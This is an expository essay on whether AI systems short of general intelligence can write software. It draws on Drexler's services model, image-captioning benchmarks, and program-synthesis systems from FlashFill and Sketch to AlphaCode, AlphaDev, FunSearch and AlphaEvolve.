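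That leads back to incomplete requests and suggests that wrong characters were never the main problem. Brooks called syntax errors "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems. Exactness also has little to do with generality, since a pocket calculator is exact and most people with general intelligence make typing mistakes.

### Many services in place of one programmer

The AI in the 2012 comment is a single program that understands every question. Another comment in the same discussion described thousands of teams writing thousands of narrow programs that work together, with people in between. Drexler's model is similar, except that AI gradually takes over the teams' work too.

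Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, describes its basic unit, the service, as an AI system that does a particular task within limits on what it produces, how long it takes and what resources it uses. Services can call on other services. For the dentist's booking program, one service might discuss proposals with the practice and ask about anything unclear, while another predicts which proposals patients would dislike. Others would design the program, write it, look for security holes, test it before release and upgrade it in use. The service that writes the code would need a good specification but wouldn't need to know how to interview a receptionist. Services can also work together to produce new services, so the collection can grow without any one service becoming generally intelligent.

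For the two theses, it matters whether "the system" means one service or the whole collection. Shah points out that creating a service is itself a task, so a complete collection can respond to any new task by creating a service for it, and is generally intelligent as a whole. Drexler agrees, and equates general intelligence with a general ability to develop capabilities. A complete collection would therefore not be a counterexample to the negative thesis, but an earlier collection that could develop business software and do little else would be one. Drexler expected services to become comprehensive only gradually, which allows for such incomplete collections.

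Ngo doubted that work divides up so neatly. Writing the critique meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly updating it, and Ngo couldn't see how one service would understand an idea while another wrote about it. Software design may be similar. Brooks observed that the systems with passionate fans, such as Unix, were designed by one person or a few. Ngo also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient.

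Ngo's objection about coordination is the closest to the argument from incomplete requests. Even if every service is narrow, something has to combine them for each new task, and that seems to take a broad understanding of the world. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. Their disagreement would then be about how well such a system competes with a unified one, which matters a great deal for predicting which kind of AI companies will build but less for whether bounded services can write software, since an inefficient system could still do that. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

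Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, raised a related problem with the example of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little data to train it on, and a narrow system would easily miss consequences that have no precedent. A general-purpose reasoner might manage, but then general AI would already exist. Shah had no detailed design to offer, but replied that AI has kept taking on more complex tasks, and that one could perhaps break a hard question into simpler ones until existing systems could answer each. This is a weak answer for someone who doubts that tasks can be broken up this way. But the example is also unusually hard, because people are bad at forecasting the effects of new technologies, and software such as a booking system doesn't require such forecasts.

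Wei Dai also asked why someone couldn't build an AGI by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving the pair access to the internet. Shah accepted that such a pair would be generally intelligent, and disputed only that it would have the dangerous long-term goals people associate with AGI. If the pair would be generally intelligent, there might be only a short period in which services can program but are not generally intelligent when combined, though the positive thesis doesn't require that period to be long.

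Shah's own objection was about performance. In computer vision and language processing, single systems trained end to end on the whole task had outperformed systems that people assembled from separate parts. Shah therefore expected services to arrive first and unified systems to overtake them later. Drexler replied by email that unified agents look simpler and more efficient only because their mechanisms are hidden. Another commenter proposed training the services together as a compromise, so that a shared language service, for instance, would learn from the errors of the translators and classifiers that use it. Shah broadly agreed that there was a spectrum, but expected the connections between services trained this way to become harder for people to interpret.

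The critics have proved mostly right on this point, since one language model can translate, answer legal questions and write code. Drexler later acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his case that a unified system would be more complex. The 2012 commenter was also right to expect that an AI able to write many kinds of tool would need broad understanding, or at least something that serves the same purpose. But GPT-4 already had a good deal of that breadth in 2023, while still far short of general intelligence.

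## Image captioning as evidence

The arguments so far started from what programming requires. Another approach starts from what systems weaker than general intelligence can already do and asks how far that is from programming. In 2015, some people took this approach with image captioning, the task of describing a picture in a sentence. Captioning requires both vision and language, and machines had gone from nearly useless to passable at it in about two years.

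### How the captioners worked

Older captioning systems detected objects in a picture and put their names into sentence templates. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues at Google, 2014) used a single neural network instead. The team borrowed the design from machine translation, where an encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder turns the numbers into a sentence in another language. They replaced the sentence encoder with one for pictures.

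This encoder was a convolutional network, which passes many layers of small filters over a picture. It had already learned to recognise objects in labelled photographs, and it summarised the picture as a list of numbers. The decoder received this list once, at the start. It then generated the caption word by word, much as a language model does, and updated its memory after each word. It stopped when it produced a special stop word.

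Both parts learned from captions that people had written. For a picture I and a human caption S made up of the words S₁ to S_N, the probability of the caption breaks down word by word:

log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Training looks for the network's adjustable numbers θ that make the human captions as probable as possible:

θ* = arg max Σ log p(S | I; θ), summed over all pairs of a picture and a caption

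Captioning models are trained like language models, except that they predict each word from a picture as well as the preceding words. The largest collection of good captions was Microsoft's COCO, with 82,783 training pictures and five captions for each.

*From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes Microsoft's captioner, which worked in three stages. A network detected which of 1,000 common words applied to parts of the picture, a language model arranged those words into hundreds of candidate sentences, and a final stage ranked the candidates, partly by how well each matched the whole picture.

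### Was captioning superhuman?

By one popular score it was, as early as 2014. The score is BLEU, which Papineni (2002) presented as a cheap and fast way to evaluate machine translations. It measures how many word sequences a machine's sentence shares with sentences that people wrote. Let pₙ be the share of the machine's n-word sequences that also occur in a human reference. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

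where B is a penalty for short sentences. It equals 1 if the machine's sentence is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), for a reference of r words and a machine sentence of c words.

Suppose the human caption is "a cat sitting on top of a bed" and the machine produces "a dog sitting on top of a bed". Seven of the machine's eight words match, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, four of its six three-word sequences and three of its five four-word sequences. The score is the fourth root of 7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 1/4, or about 71%, even though the caption names the wrong animal. "A kitten lying on the blankets" might describe the same picture well, but it scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Researchers reduce this problem by using several references and pooling the counts over thousands of pictures, but a system can still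 gain more from common phrasing than from accuracy.

Platt, one of the research managers, reported Microsoft's result in a blog post, *Rapid Progress in Automatic Image Captioning*. The team scored one human caption per picture against four others, as if a machine had written it, and the human captions got a BLEU score of 19.32%. Their system got 21.05%. Platt told readers to take this "superhuman BLEU score with a gigantic boulder of salt". On METEOR, a score that also accepts synonyms, the system got 20.71% and the human captions got 24.07%. In a blind test, people thought the system's caption was at least as good as the human one for only 23.3% of pictures.

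One of Platt's examples helps explain the discrepancy. The system's caption, "A cat sitting on top of a bed", was correct. The human caption used 22 words to describe a person on the bed behind an open laptop, with a cat looking at the screen. People notice different things, so their captions overlap less than one might expect. A network trained to make typical captions probable mentions the sort of thing most people would, which raises its BLEU score. Fang and colleagues had also tuned their ranking stage to maximise BLEU. Their improved version equalled or beat human captions on 12 of 14 automatic measures, yet judges rated its captions as good as human ones or better only 34% of the time.

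In the 2015 COCO competition, human judges evaluated the 15 most promising entries. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in a follow-up also called *Show and Tell*, report the results for the two joint winners and for captions written by people.

| Judges' verdict | Google | Microsoft | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken for human | 31.7% | 32.2% | 67.5% |
| As good as a human caption or better | 27.3% | 26.8% | 63.8% |
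| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Amount of detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Judges thought about 32% of the best machine captions were written by humans, compared with about 68% of the human captions. The human captions ranked 13th out of 16 by BLEU score.

*Seeing More Clearly*, a Communications of the ACM news article about the competition, opens with a photograph of a baby holding a toothbrush. Stanford's captioner had described the baby as a young boy holding a baseball bat. Fei-Fei Li, who directed the Stanford laboratory, thought computers described pictures about as well as a three-year-old and were a long way from the level of an educated adult. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that captioners were still prone to naming objects that weren't in the picture, and warned that the standard scores could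 miss this because they only compare a caption with other captions.

In October 2020, Microsoft announced that it had reached and beaten "human parity" in captioning. The test was nocaps, a set of 15,100 pictures introduced in *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2019). The pictures include nearly 400 kinds of object that rarely or never occur in the training captions. *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft's system, which first learned the names of objects from tagged pictures without captions. It scored 86.6 on CIDEr, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to distinctive words, and human captions scored 85.3. But the system's lead came from pictures of familiar objects. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, which nocaps was built to test, it scored 80.1 and people scored 91.6. People also did better overall on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that captions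 mention, scoring 14.6 to the system's 12.4.

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence of human-level captioning. The researchers collected detailed descriptions of the same pictures from 14 models and from people, then asked graduate students to compare them in anonymous pairs, penalising invented objects heavily and ignoring style. The students cast 6,522 votes, averaging 142 seconds per vote. From these votes, the researchers estimated a strength s for each competitor, such that i beats j with probability 1/(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)). OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked level with or above the human descriptions. The models still had trouble with unusual scenes, small but important details and reading the time on clocks.

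CapArena predates the models of 2026, which are much stronger in general. Researchers are also still looking for ways to score captions without comparing them with human ones, as in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026). In any case, captioning was not superhuman in 2015, when people were drawing conclusions from it about software. It reached roughly human level about ten years later, in a model that could do many other things but was still well short of general intelligence.

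### A program that nobody wrote

There are at least three largely unrelated ways to argue from image captioning that AI short of general intelligence can write software. One is that a trained captioner is itself a program. It takes a picture and returns a sentence, and its behavior depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that no person wrote.

Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on captioning at Stanford, made this point about neural networks in general in the essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary software, a programmer writes every line. In Software 2.0, people supply a goal, such as matching a set of examples, and a rough network design. An optimisation procedure then searches for weights that work. Karpathy reported having tried to write weights directly and finding it "kind of hard".

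Gradient descent finds the weights by repeatedly nudging each one in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. Nobody thinks it is generally intelligent, but what it produces isn't trivial. On one set of pictures, Google's captioner scored 59 on a version of BLEU that counts only single words, compared with 25 for BabyTalk, a hand-built template system, and 69 for people. If nobody programmed the captioner, then AI short of general intelligence has been able to write non-trivial software since at least 2014.

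But people did program it, in the sense that matters here. Vinyals and colleagues describe doing a lot of engineering to prepare for the competition. They first trained the picture network along with the decoder from the start, which ruined the picture network, so they froze it for the first 500,000 training steps. They combined 15 separately trained networks. They also found that the software chose better captions when it kept track of three candidate sentences instead of 20. Together with a better picture network and a change to the training schedule, these changes raised their BLEU score by eight points. The people who wrote the COCO captions couldn't have done any of this without learning to program. Karpathy doesn't claim that programmers disappear either. He describes the dataset and the network design as the new source code, and calls the people who label data "2.0 programmers".

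The case is stronger when the design and the training code are ready-made, as Karpathy noted they increasingly were. Suppose the dentist sorts ten thousand X-rays by whether they show decay and uploads them to a service that trains a classifier automatically. Someone who can't program could do this, and nobody built the service for this particular classifier. The result is a useful program that would be very hard to write by hand. By the standard used here, it counts as software made without human programmers by a system far weaker than general intelligence.

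Defenders of the negative thesis could fairly reply that this isn't the kind of software they meant. Karpathy recommends the method for problems where the program is hard to design but people can easily and repeatedly measure how well it works. The rules of the dentist's booking system, by contrast, are easy to state but must hold every time. A network that learned from a million old bookings and got 99% of new ones right would still mishandle one in a hundred. Karpathy also acknowledges that large networks are very hard to understand and can fail without anyone noticing. Trained weights are a good reason to reject the claim that weak systems can't make any complex program, but we can't infer much from them about payroll systems, compilers or the code that AI researchers write.

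### Captions as non-trivial output

A vaguer argument is that captions are non-trivial output, so a weak system that can produce them might also be able to produce non-trivial programs. This assumes that the captioning systems were composing their captions. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption in *Language Models for Image Captioning* by building a competing system that couldn't compose captions.

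For each new picture, their method found the 90 most similar training pictures and collected the roughly 450 captions that people had written for them. It then picked the caption that overlapped most with the others and reused it word for word. This scored 26.0% on BLEU, and a neural captioner much like Google's scored 25.7%. The neural captioner also copied a lot, with 60.3% of its captions appearing word for word in the training data, compared with 4.8% of captions by people. Vinyals and colleagues had found 80% for their own system. Photographs of food are common in COCO, and "a close up of a plate of food" fits many of them.

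The captioning systems did more than copy. Microsoft's three-stage system repeated training captions only 30% of the time, and judges rated 34.0% of its captions at least equal to human ones, against 27.6% for the copying method. On the fifth of test pictures that least resembled the training pictures, Devlin and colleagues found that the Microsoft system scored 20.9% and copying scored 18.4%. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports that people preferred newly composed captions to borrowed ones. So the systems could combine familiar things in new ways, but they often didn't need to.

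Even entirely original captions would only weakly support the argument. COCO captions average about ten words, and a caption, like an essay, can still be good with a wrong word in it, so captioning doesn't test for the exactness that programs need. Captions also can't be run to find their faults, as programs can, so their quality couldn't show how much such checks would later help code-writing systems.

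### From describing pictures to solving problems

In the 2015 forum discussion mentioned earlier, someone posted the opening of an essay in which Karpathy marvelled at how well a simple recurrent network, the type used in caption decoders, had learned to describe images. Later in the essay, he trained such networks on other text, including C source code. The post's title suggested that strong AI might be near. One member looked at about two dozen captions, estimated that a third were passable, and couldn't see the relevance.

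In reply, another member compared describing a picture to writing code that solves a problem, and added that a system able to generate code might even modify its own.

The critic who objected that the output only looked like code thought it was not much better than the output of an n-gram Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word or character according to what usually follows the previous few. Someone else thought this was too harsh, because the network indented its lines correctly and closed its brackets and quotation marks, which Markov chains do badly. But they agreed that the network understood the code no better than a Markov chain would.

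Another member questioned whether the test was fair, since the network had seen only a long stream of C. It had never seen what a program does when it runs, or the definitions of the library functions that the code called. A person who knew nothing about programming might also learn only to write C-like gibberish from this material. The member argued that the critic would have a better case if someone asked such networks for programs with specified properties and showed that they couldn't learn to write them. So far, people had let the network hallucinate and then argued about how realistic the results were. A different member pointed out that people's own code rarely runs correctly the first time, and suggested that a network could also improve a program step by step.

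The comparison with captioning is sound mathematically, because training a model to write a program from a problem description uses the same objective as training one to write a caption from a picture.

But a caption mostly describes what is visible in the picture, while writing a program often requires a method that the problem description doesn't contain. Nobody knew in 2015 whether training on this objective would teach a network to find such methods.

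### Codex and AlphaCode

It did, to a surprising extent. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained further on published code, powered the first version of GitHub Copilot in 2021. Early in 2022, DeepMind presented AlphaCode, which wrote programs for programming contest problems. Such problems come close to the test the forum member had asked for, because each has a full description in English and example inputs with the correct outputs, and a program either solves it or doesn't.

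The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked through some of the problems and found AlphaCode's results astounding. One of them, which Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, describes, is a story about singers. Underneath the story is a set of equations. With four singers, one has to find whole numbers a₁ to a₄ from four known totals b₁ to b₄:

- a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + 4a₄ = b₁
- 4a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃ + 3a₄ = b₂
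- 3a₁ + 4a₂ + a₃ + 2a₄ = b₃
- 2a₁ + 3a₂ + 4a₃ + a₄ = b₄

The standard method for solving equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of equations. A shortcut starts by adding all four equations, which gives 10s = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄, where s is the sum of the unknowns. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 4a₁ − s = b₂ − b₁, so a₁ = (s + b₂ − b₁)/4, and the other unknowns follow in the same way. This shortcut takes time proportional only to the number of singers. AlphaCode's program used a fast method of this kind. The method isn't in the story, so the program did more than restate the problem or look like code.

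AlphaCode needed a lot of help to solve about a third of the problems it was given, a result Aaronson compared to that of a mediocre human programmer. It had trained on tens of thousands of contest problems and millions of solutions. For each new problem it generated about a million candidate programs, filtered them on the examples, and used further tricks to choose among the thousands that remained. The people who set the contest had written those examples, which supplied correct outputs to check the programs against. When a developer commented that the hard part of the job was finding out what the customer wanted, Aaronson agreed that this would probably be harder for AI.

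A colleague of Aaronson's suspected that the method wouldn't scale, because the number of candidates might have to grow exponentially with the length of the program. This is the problem of wrong characters again, and coding agents have largely avoided it by repairing a faulty program instead of starting over.

### Why captioning is still weak evidence

The forum member who argued from image captioning to code correctly predicted what would happen, but captioning was not good evidence for the prediction. The captioning models of 2015 would have performed just as well if neural networks had never learned to write anything better than gibberish that looked like C. Captioning depended on large numbers of examples and a tolerance for errors, and it was an open question whether the same conditions would be enough for programming.

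The forum had a similar argument the next year, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional at the board game Go. Some members took this as a sign that current methods were close to the foundations of human intelligence. One objected that people could have made the same argument when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess. They would have been wrong to expect general intelligence soon after, since those programs relied on searching through possible moves, which did not carry over to most other tasks. Anyone arguing from captioning needs a reason to think its methods would carry over to programming when those of chess programs didn't.

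The design of Google's image captioner, more than its captions, gave a reason to think that AI short of general intelligence could write software. The captioner was a translation system with a different encoder, so the same kind of network had already worked on two rather different tasks. This made it more plausible that it would also work for writing software, at least given enough examples, and published code provided plenty. Captioning was therefore some evidence that one general method of learning could replace a lot of specialised engineering. Machine translation was closer evidence of the same thing, because its input was also text.

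The sceptics' forecasts were also wrong, in their case too pessimistic. Karpathy guessed that accuracy on a standard image-recognition test would peak at 85% to 90%, but it had reached 95% by 2015. Li's "long way off" turned out to be about ten years. Such mistakes are a reason to distrust confident claims about what neural networks will never do, including claims about code. But they don't show which tasks the networks will master next, and Codex and AlphaCode have made it unnecessary to infer programming ability from other tasks.

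## Programs produced by narrow systems

Long before Codex and AlphaCode, much simpler systems wrote working programs. They included a spreadsheet feature and a search through processor instructions. Nobody thinks either is generally intelligent, so the dispute is only about what they wrote and how much programming people did to make that possible.

### FlashFill

FlashFill, which Microsoft put into Excel 2013, is probably the system with the most users. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe it as a first mass-market product of its kind. The user types one or more examples of the desired output next to a column of data, and FlashFill finds a program that produces those outputs and runs it on the other rows.

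The idea for FlashFill came from online help forums. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a user who wanted to extract phone numbers from messy lines of text and posted a few examples. An expert replied with a program that took the 12 characters after the first "]", but it failed on a line without a bracket. The next program looked for the first hyphen and failed on a customer with a hyphenated name. The third searched for the pattern of a phone number and worked. Such exchanges could take days, and FlashFill was meant to replace the expert.

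Gulwani's system writes programs in a small language for manipulating text. A program can copy part of the input, insert fixed text, join pieces together, repeat a step, and treat different kinds of input differently. Gulwani left out some common ways of describing text patterns because including them would have made the search for programs much slower.

Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, use a column of phone numbers that someone wants in a uniform format. Suppose the user gives two examples:

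| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 323-708-7700 | 323-708-7700 |
| (425)-706-7709 | 425-706-7709 |

Many programs fit both. Three of them are:

- A: copy the first number, then everything from the first hyphen to the end.
- B: copy the first number, then the last nine characters.
- C: copy the first number, insert a hyphen, copy the second number, insert a hyphen, copy the third number.

The published ranking rules prefer programs that join fewer pieces, which puts A and B ahead of C. They also prefer landmarks in the text, such as a hyphen, to counting characters, so A beats B. But the next input is 510.220.5586, and A produces nothing because there is no hyphen to find. The user types 510-220-5586 as a third example. Neither A nor B can produce this, since both copy their hyphens from the input, but C can, and it is the program the user wanted. (The ranking can also take the other rows into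 account and demote a program that fails on them, which might have made the third example unnecessary.)

C fails on 235 7654, which has no area code. One more example can lead to a program with two cases. If the input contains three numbers, the new program does what C does. Otherwise, it inserts the default code 425 and a hyphen before the two numbers it finds.

Far too many programs fit an example for FlashFill to list them all. The output 425-706-7709 has 12 characters, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to cut it into pieces, and usually many ways to produce each piece. FlashFill stores the programs in a graph with one node for each of the 13 positions in the output and an arrow from each position to every later one. Each of the 78 arrows holds the ways of producing the text it spans. Any path from the first node to the last, with one way chosen for each arrow, is a program. To handle several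 examples, FlashFill builds a graph for each and keeps the programs they have in common.

Synthesis took less than a tenth of a second on average across more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team. Gulwani found that users typically needed one to four rounds of examples, and reports that the prototype synthesised part of itself. Gulwani and colleagues later added table lookups, so that the system could, for example, calculate a shopkeeper's prices from an item's name and date of sale. That version solved more than 50 tasks with at most three examples each, while typically tracking about 10²⁰ candidate expressions.

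A clerk who can't program can do everything FlashFill requires of its user, so the programs it produces have no human programmer by the standard used here. But they are tiny, and most are only grade 0.

### Filling the holes in a program

Examples rarely determine a program completely. Sketch, a system built by Solar-Lezama and colleagues, starts from more information. The programmer writes a program with holes (the sketch) and a reference program that is correct but perhaps slow.

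Let P(h, x) be the output of the sketch on input x when the holes contain the values h, and let S(x) be the output of the reference program. Sketch has to find an h for which P(h, x) = S(x) for every x. There are usually too many inputs to try, so it works with a short list of them:

1. Find values h that give the right output for every input on the list.
2. Look for an input on which the sketch, filled in with these values, gives a wrong output.
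3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, stop.

Sketch gives both searches to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a large set of logical conditions. An input found in step 2 is a counterexample, so the method is called counterexample-guided synthesis.

Suppose the reference program adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The programmer thinks there is a formula of the form n × (n + a) / b but doesn't remember a and b. The list starts with n = 1, where the right answer is 1. The values a = 0 and b = 1 work for this input, giving the formula n². Step 2 finds that n = 2 gives 4 instead of 3. The holes now have to satisfy both (1 + a)/b = 1 and 2(2 + a)/b = 3, and the only solution is a = 1 and b = 2. No counterexample remains, so two inputs were enough to find a formula that works for every n. In practice, Sketch checks inputs only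 up to a chosen size, so the programmer has to justify the formula separately for larger inputs.

The method can do much harder things. In 2006, Solar-Lezama and colleagues reported that Sketch had taken about an hour to produce the most complex part of an efficient implementation of AES, a widely used encryption standard. But this is weak evidence for the positive thesis, because Sketch's users are programmers who write a complete program and most of another one before Sketch does anything.

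### Whole programs in one domain

Some domain-specific systems came closer to replacing the programmer. One was Amphion, which a group at NASA's Ames Research Center built in the 1990s for planetary scientists. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had a library of hundreds of FORTRAN subroutines for calculating the positions of planets, moons and spacecraft and how they look from one another. To use it, a person had to learn which subroutines to call, in what order, and with which units and coordinate systems.

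With Amphion, a scientist drew a diagram instead. To find the angle of sunlight at the point on Jupiter directly below a spacecraft, for instance, the scientist would draw the Sun, Jupiter and the spacecraft and mark how they were related. Amphion translated the diagram into a mathematical statement that an answer exists. An automatic theorem prover then proved the statement from axioms about geometry, the solar system and the subroutines. Because the proof had to construct the answer, Amphion could extract a program from it. The program could include steps the scientist might not have thought of, such as correcting for the time light takes to travel.

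Amphion's programs consisted of up to a few dozen subroutine calls and usually took minutes to produce. Someone who knew the library well could have written many of them fairly quickly, but a skilled programmer who was new to it might have needed several hours. That would make some of them grade 1. The scientists didn't have to program, although specialists had put a lot of work into the axioms and programmers had written the subroutines. This preparation covered the whole domain, like a general-purpose harness, so nobody had to repeat it for each program. Amphion therefore has a good claim to be a narrow system that wrote small but useful programs without human programmers.

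KIDS, which Douglas Smith developed at the Kestrel Institute in California, could produce more demanding programs but required more of its users. The user wrote a formal specification and chose a general strategy, such as dividing a problem into smaller ones. KIDS worked out an algorithm that fitted the strategy, and the user then selected transformations to make it faster. Smith's group derived dozens of algorithms this way. The most impressive results were programs that scheduled military transport, one of which assigned more than 15,000 movements of people and cargo to ships and aircraft in little over a minute. However, users had to be experts in algorithm design, and they made the most important decisions themselves.

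Tools that generate parts of compilers are a more ordinary case. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* mentions them as an example of synthesis that works because the specification language is small. The designer of a programming language writes its grammar, and the tool turns this into a program that analyses code written in that language. Programmers have used such tools since the 1970s. The output can be thousands of lines long, but most of it is mechanical, and writing the grammar is itself a programmer's job.

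### Genetic programming

Unlike these systems, which all worked by logic or systematic search, genetic programming starts with a population of random programs. It runs them, scores the results, and keeps the better programs. It then makes new programs by swapping parts between two of those it kept or by changing a part at random, and repeats the whole process for many generations. A person has to write the scoring function but doesn't have to specify what the program should look like.

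John Koza, who did the most to establish genetic programming, counted 76 results by 2010 that he considered competitive with human work. A result could qualify if, for example, it matched a patented invention or was publishable as a new scientific result regardless of how it was found. Many were electrical circuits that did the same job as patented ones.

In these cases, the evolved "program" was a set of instructions for building a circuit, and a simulator judged the circuit. Evolving a good circuit is an achievement, but the circuit is not software. Much other work in the field evolves formulas that fit data. Michael O'Neill and Lee Spector, two prominent researchers in genetic programming, argued in 2019 that most of the field's success and attention had not been about automatic programming, and they wanted their colleagues to return to that goal. People sometimes cite Koza's list as proof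 that evolution can write software, a claim O'Neill and Spector had every reason to support if they believed it.

### Superoptimization

In 1987, Henry Massalin wrote the Superoptimizer, a program that looked for the shortest sequence of processor instructions to do a given job. It tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. It ran each on a few test inputs, which eliminated nearly all the wrong ones, and Massalin examined the remaining sequences by hand.

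Massalin's Superoptimizer found a four-instruction program that calculates the sign of a number, which is −1, 0 or 1. A programmer would normally use comparisons and jumps for this, but the program uses only arithmetic, relying on the processor's record of whether a calculation has carried a digit. Massalin hadn't built any such trick into the Superoptimizer.

Searches of this kind soon become impossible as programs get longer. With 100 possible instructions, there are 100 million sequences of four and 10³⁴ sequences of 17. Later researchers found ways to skip many useless sequences or to explore at random, preferring changes that brought a program closer to working. AlphaDev used a neural network to guide the search.

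### AlphaDev

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that writes sorting routines by playing a single-player game. At each move, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on some test inputs, then adds one instruction. It wins by producing a program that is both correct and fast, and its score depends on how many outputs are correct and on the program's length or measured speed.

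AlphaDev's learning method extended AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that had mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network identifies promising instructions and estimates how well the game will go. A tree search uses these estimates to evaluate possible sequences of instructions, and the network is then trained on the outcomes of the games. AlphaDev started without any examples of sorting programs.

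Checking the results was easy because the routines are so small. For three numbers, AlphaDev's tests covered every possible unsorted sequence. The behavior of a routine that only compares and moves values depends only on their relative order, and three numbers can be in only 13 orders, including ties. A routine that handles all 13 correctly will sort any three numbers, but there is no comparable way to test a booking system.

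| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Best human version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

One saving removes an instruction from the standard method for sorting three numbers, A, B and C. At one point, that method calculates the smallest of all three, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough. The routine for up to four numbers sorts the first three and then fits in the fourth if there is one, whereas the human version uses a separate method for each length.

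Shorter routines weren't always faster when they contained jumps, so Mankowitz and colleagues also trained AlphaDev on speeds measured on 100 machines. The resulting routines for sorting up to three, four and five numbers took 4% to 6% less time than the human versions. AlphaDev's routine for decoding a compact number format took about a third as long as the human one.

The routines for exactly three, four and five numbers are now part of the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software. Programs that sort long lists call them repeatedly for short stretches. In a forum post about the release, ericjmorey reports improvements of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for those longer than 250,000 elements. The 70% can't come mainly from the instructions in the table. The library's earlier code was presumably slower than the best human versions, so an engineer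 could have achieved much of the improvement by replacing it with one of those.

AlphaDev is as narrow as a chess program, and it found routines that experts had missed. But its developers defined the instructions, the tests and the score, and engineers integrated the result into the library, all of which required technical expertise.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch replaced random changes to programs with changes proposed by a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A person supplies the scoring program and usually a skeleton, which is an ordinary program missing one crucial function. FunSearch gives the model two earlier versions of this function from its collection, sorted by score, and the model writes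 another. An evaluator runs the new version and adds it to the collection unless it is invalid or too slow. The collection is divided into separate groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.

One of the problems was how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists lie on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6. The skeleton started with an empty collection and repeatedly added the highest-priority list it could without putting three on a line. FunSearch wrote only the function that assigned priorities. For n = 8, it found a function that builds a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any found before.

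These functions are short enough for people to read and learn from. In a related search, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that a function treated certain groups of digits alike. They restricted later searches to solutions with this symmetry and improved a bound on the size of cap sets by more than anyone had in the previous 20 years.

FunSearch was not narrow in the way AlphaDev was, because its language model, Codey, came from a family of general-purpose models. But it was surely weaker than general intelligence. The choice of model mattered little as long as the model had trained on enough code. Most of the results took about a million samples, and the model didn't have to be right often because the evaluator threw out its mistakes.

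AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as a coding agent that uses the company's Gemini models to design advanced algorithms. It can change much more than one function, in any programming language. Its best-known early result was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, so applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because one can treat a big matrix as a 4 × 4 matrix of smaller ones and use the method repeatedly. The number of steps for n × n matrices then grows roughly as n to the power log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792, instead of log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807.

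People improved on this about a month later, when *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a version that loses less precision.

For very large matrices, much better exponents were already known in theory. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August. Their reformulation of the problem and new optimization program accounted for about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve contributed the rest by improving that program. Two months later, OpenAI used a different mathematical route to prove that the exponent is at most 2.25, a far bigger advance. The proof didn't construct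 the algorithms. Pass (2026) supplied an explicit one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but its enormous fixed overhead would make it useless in practice.

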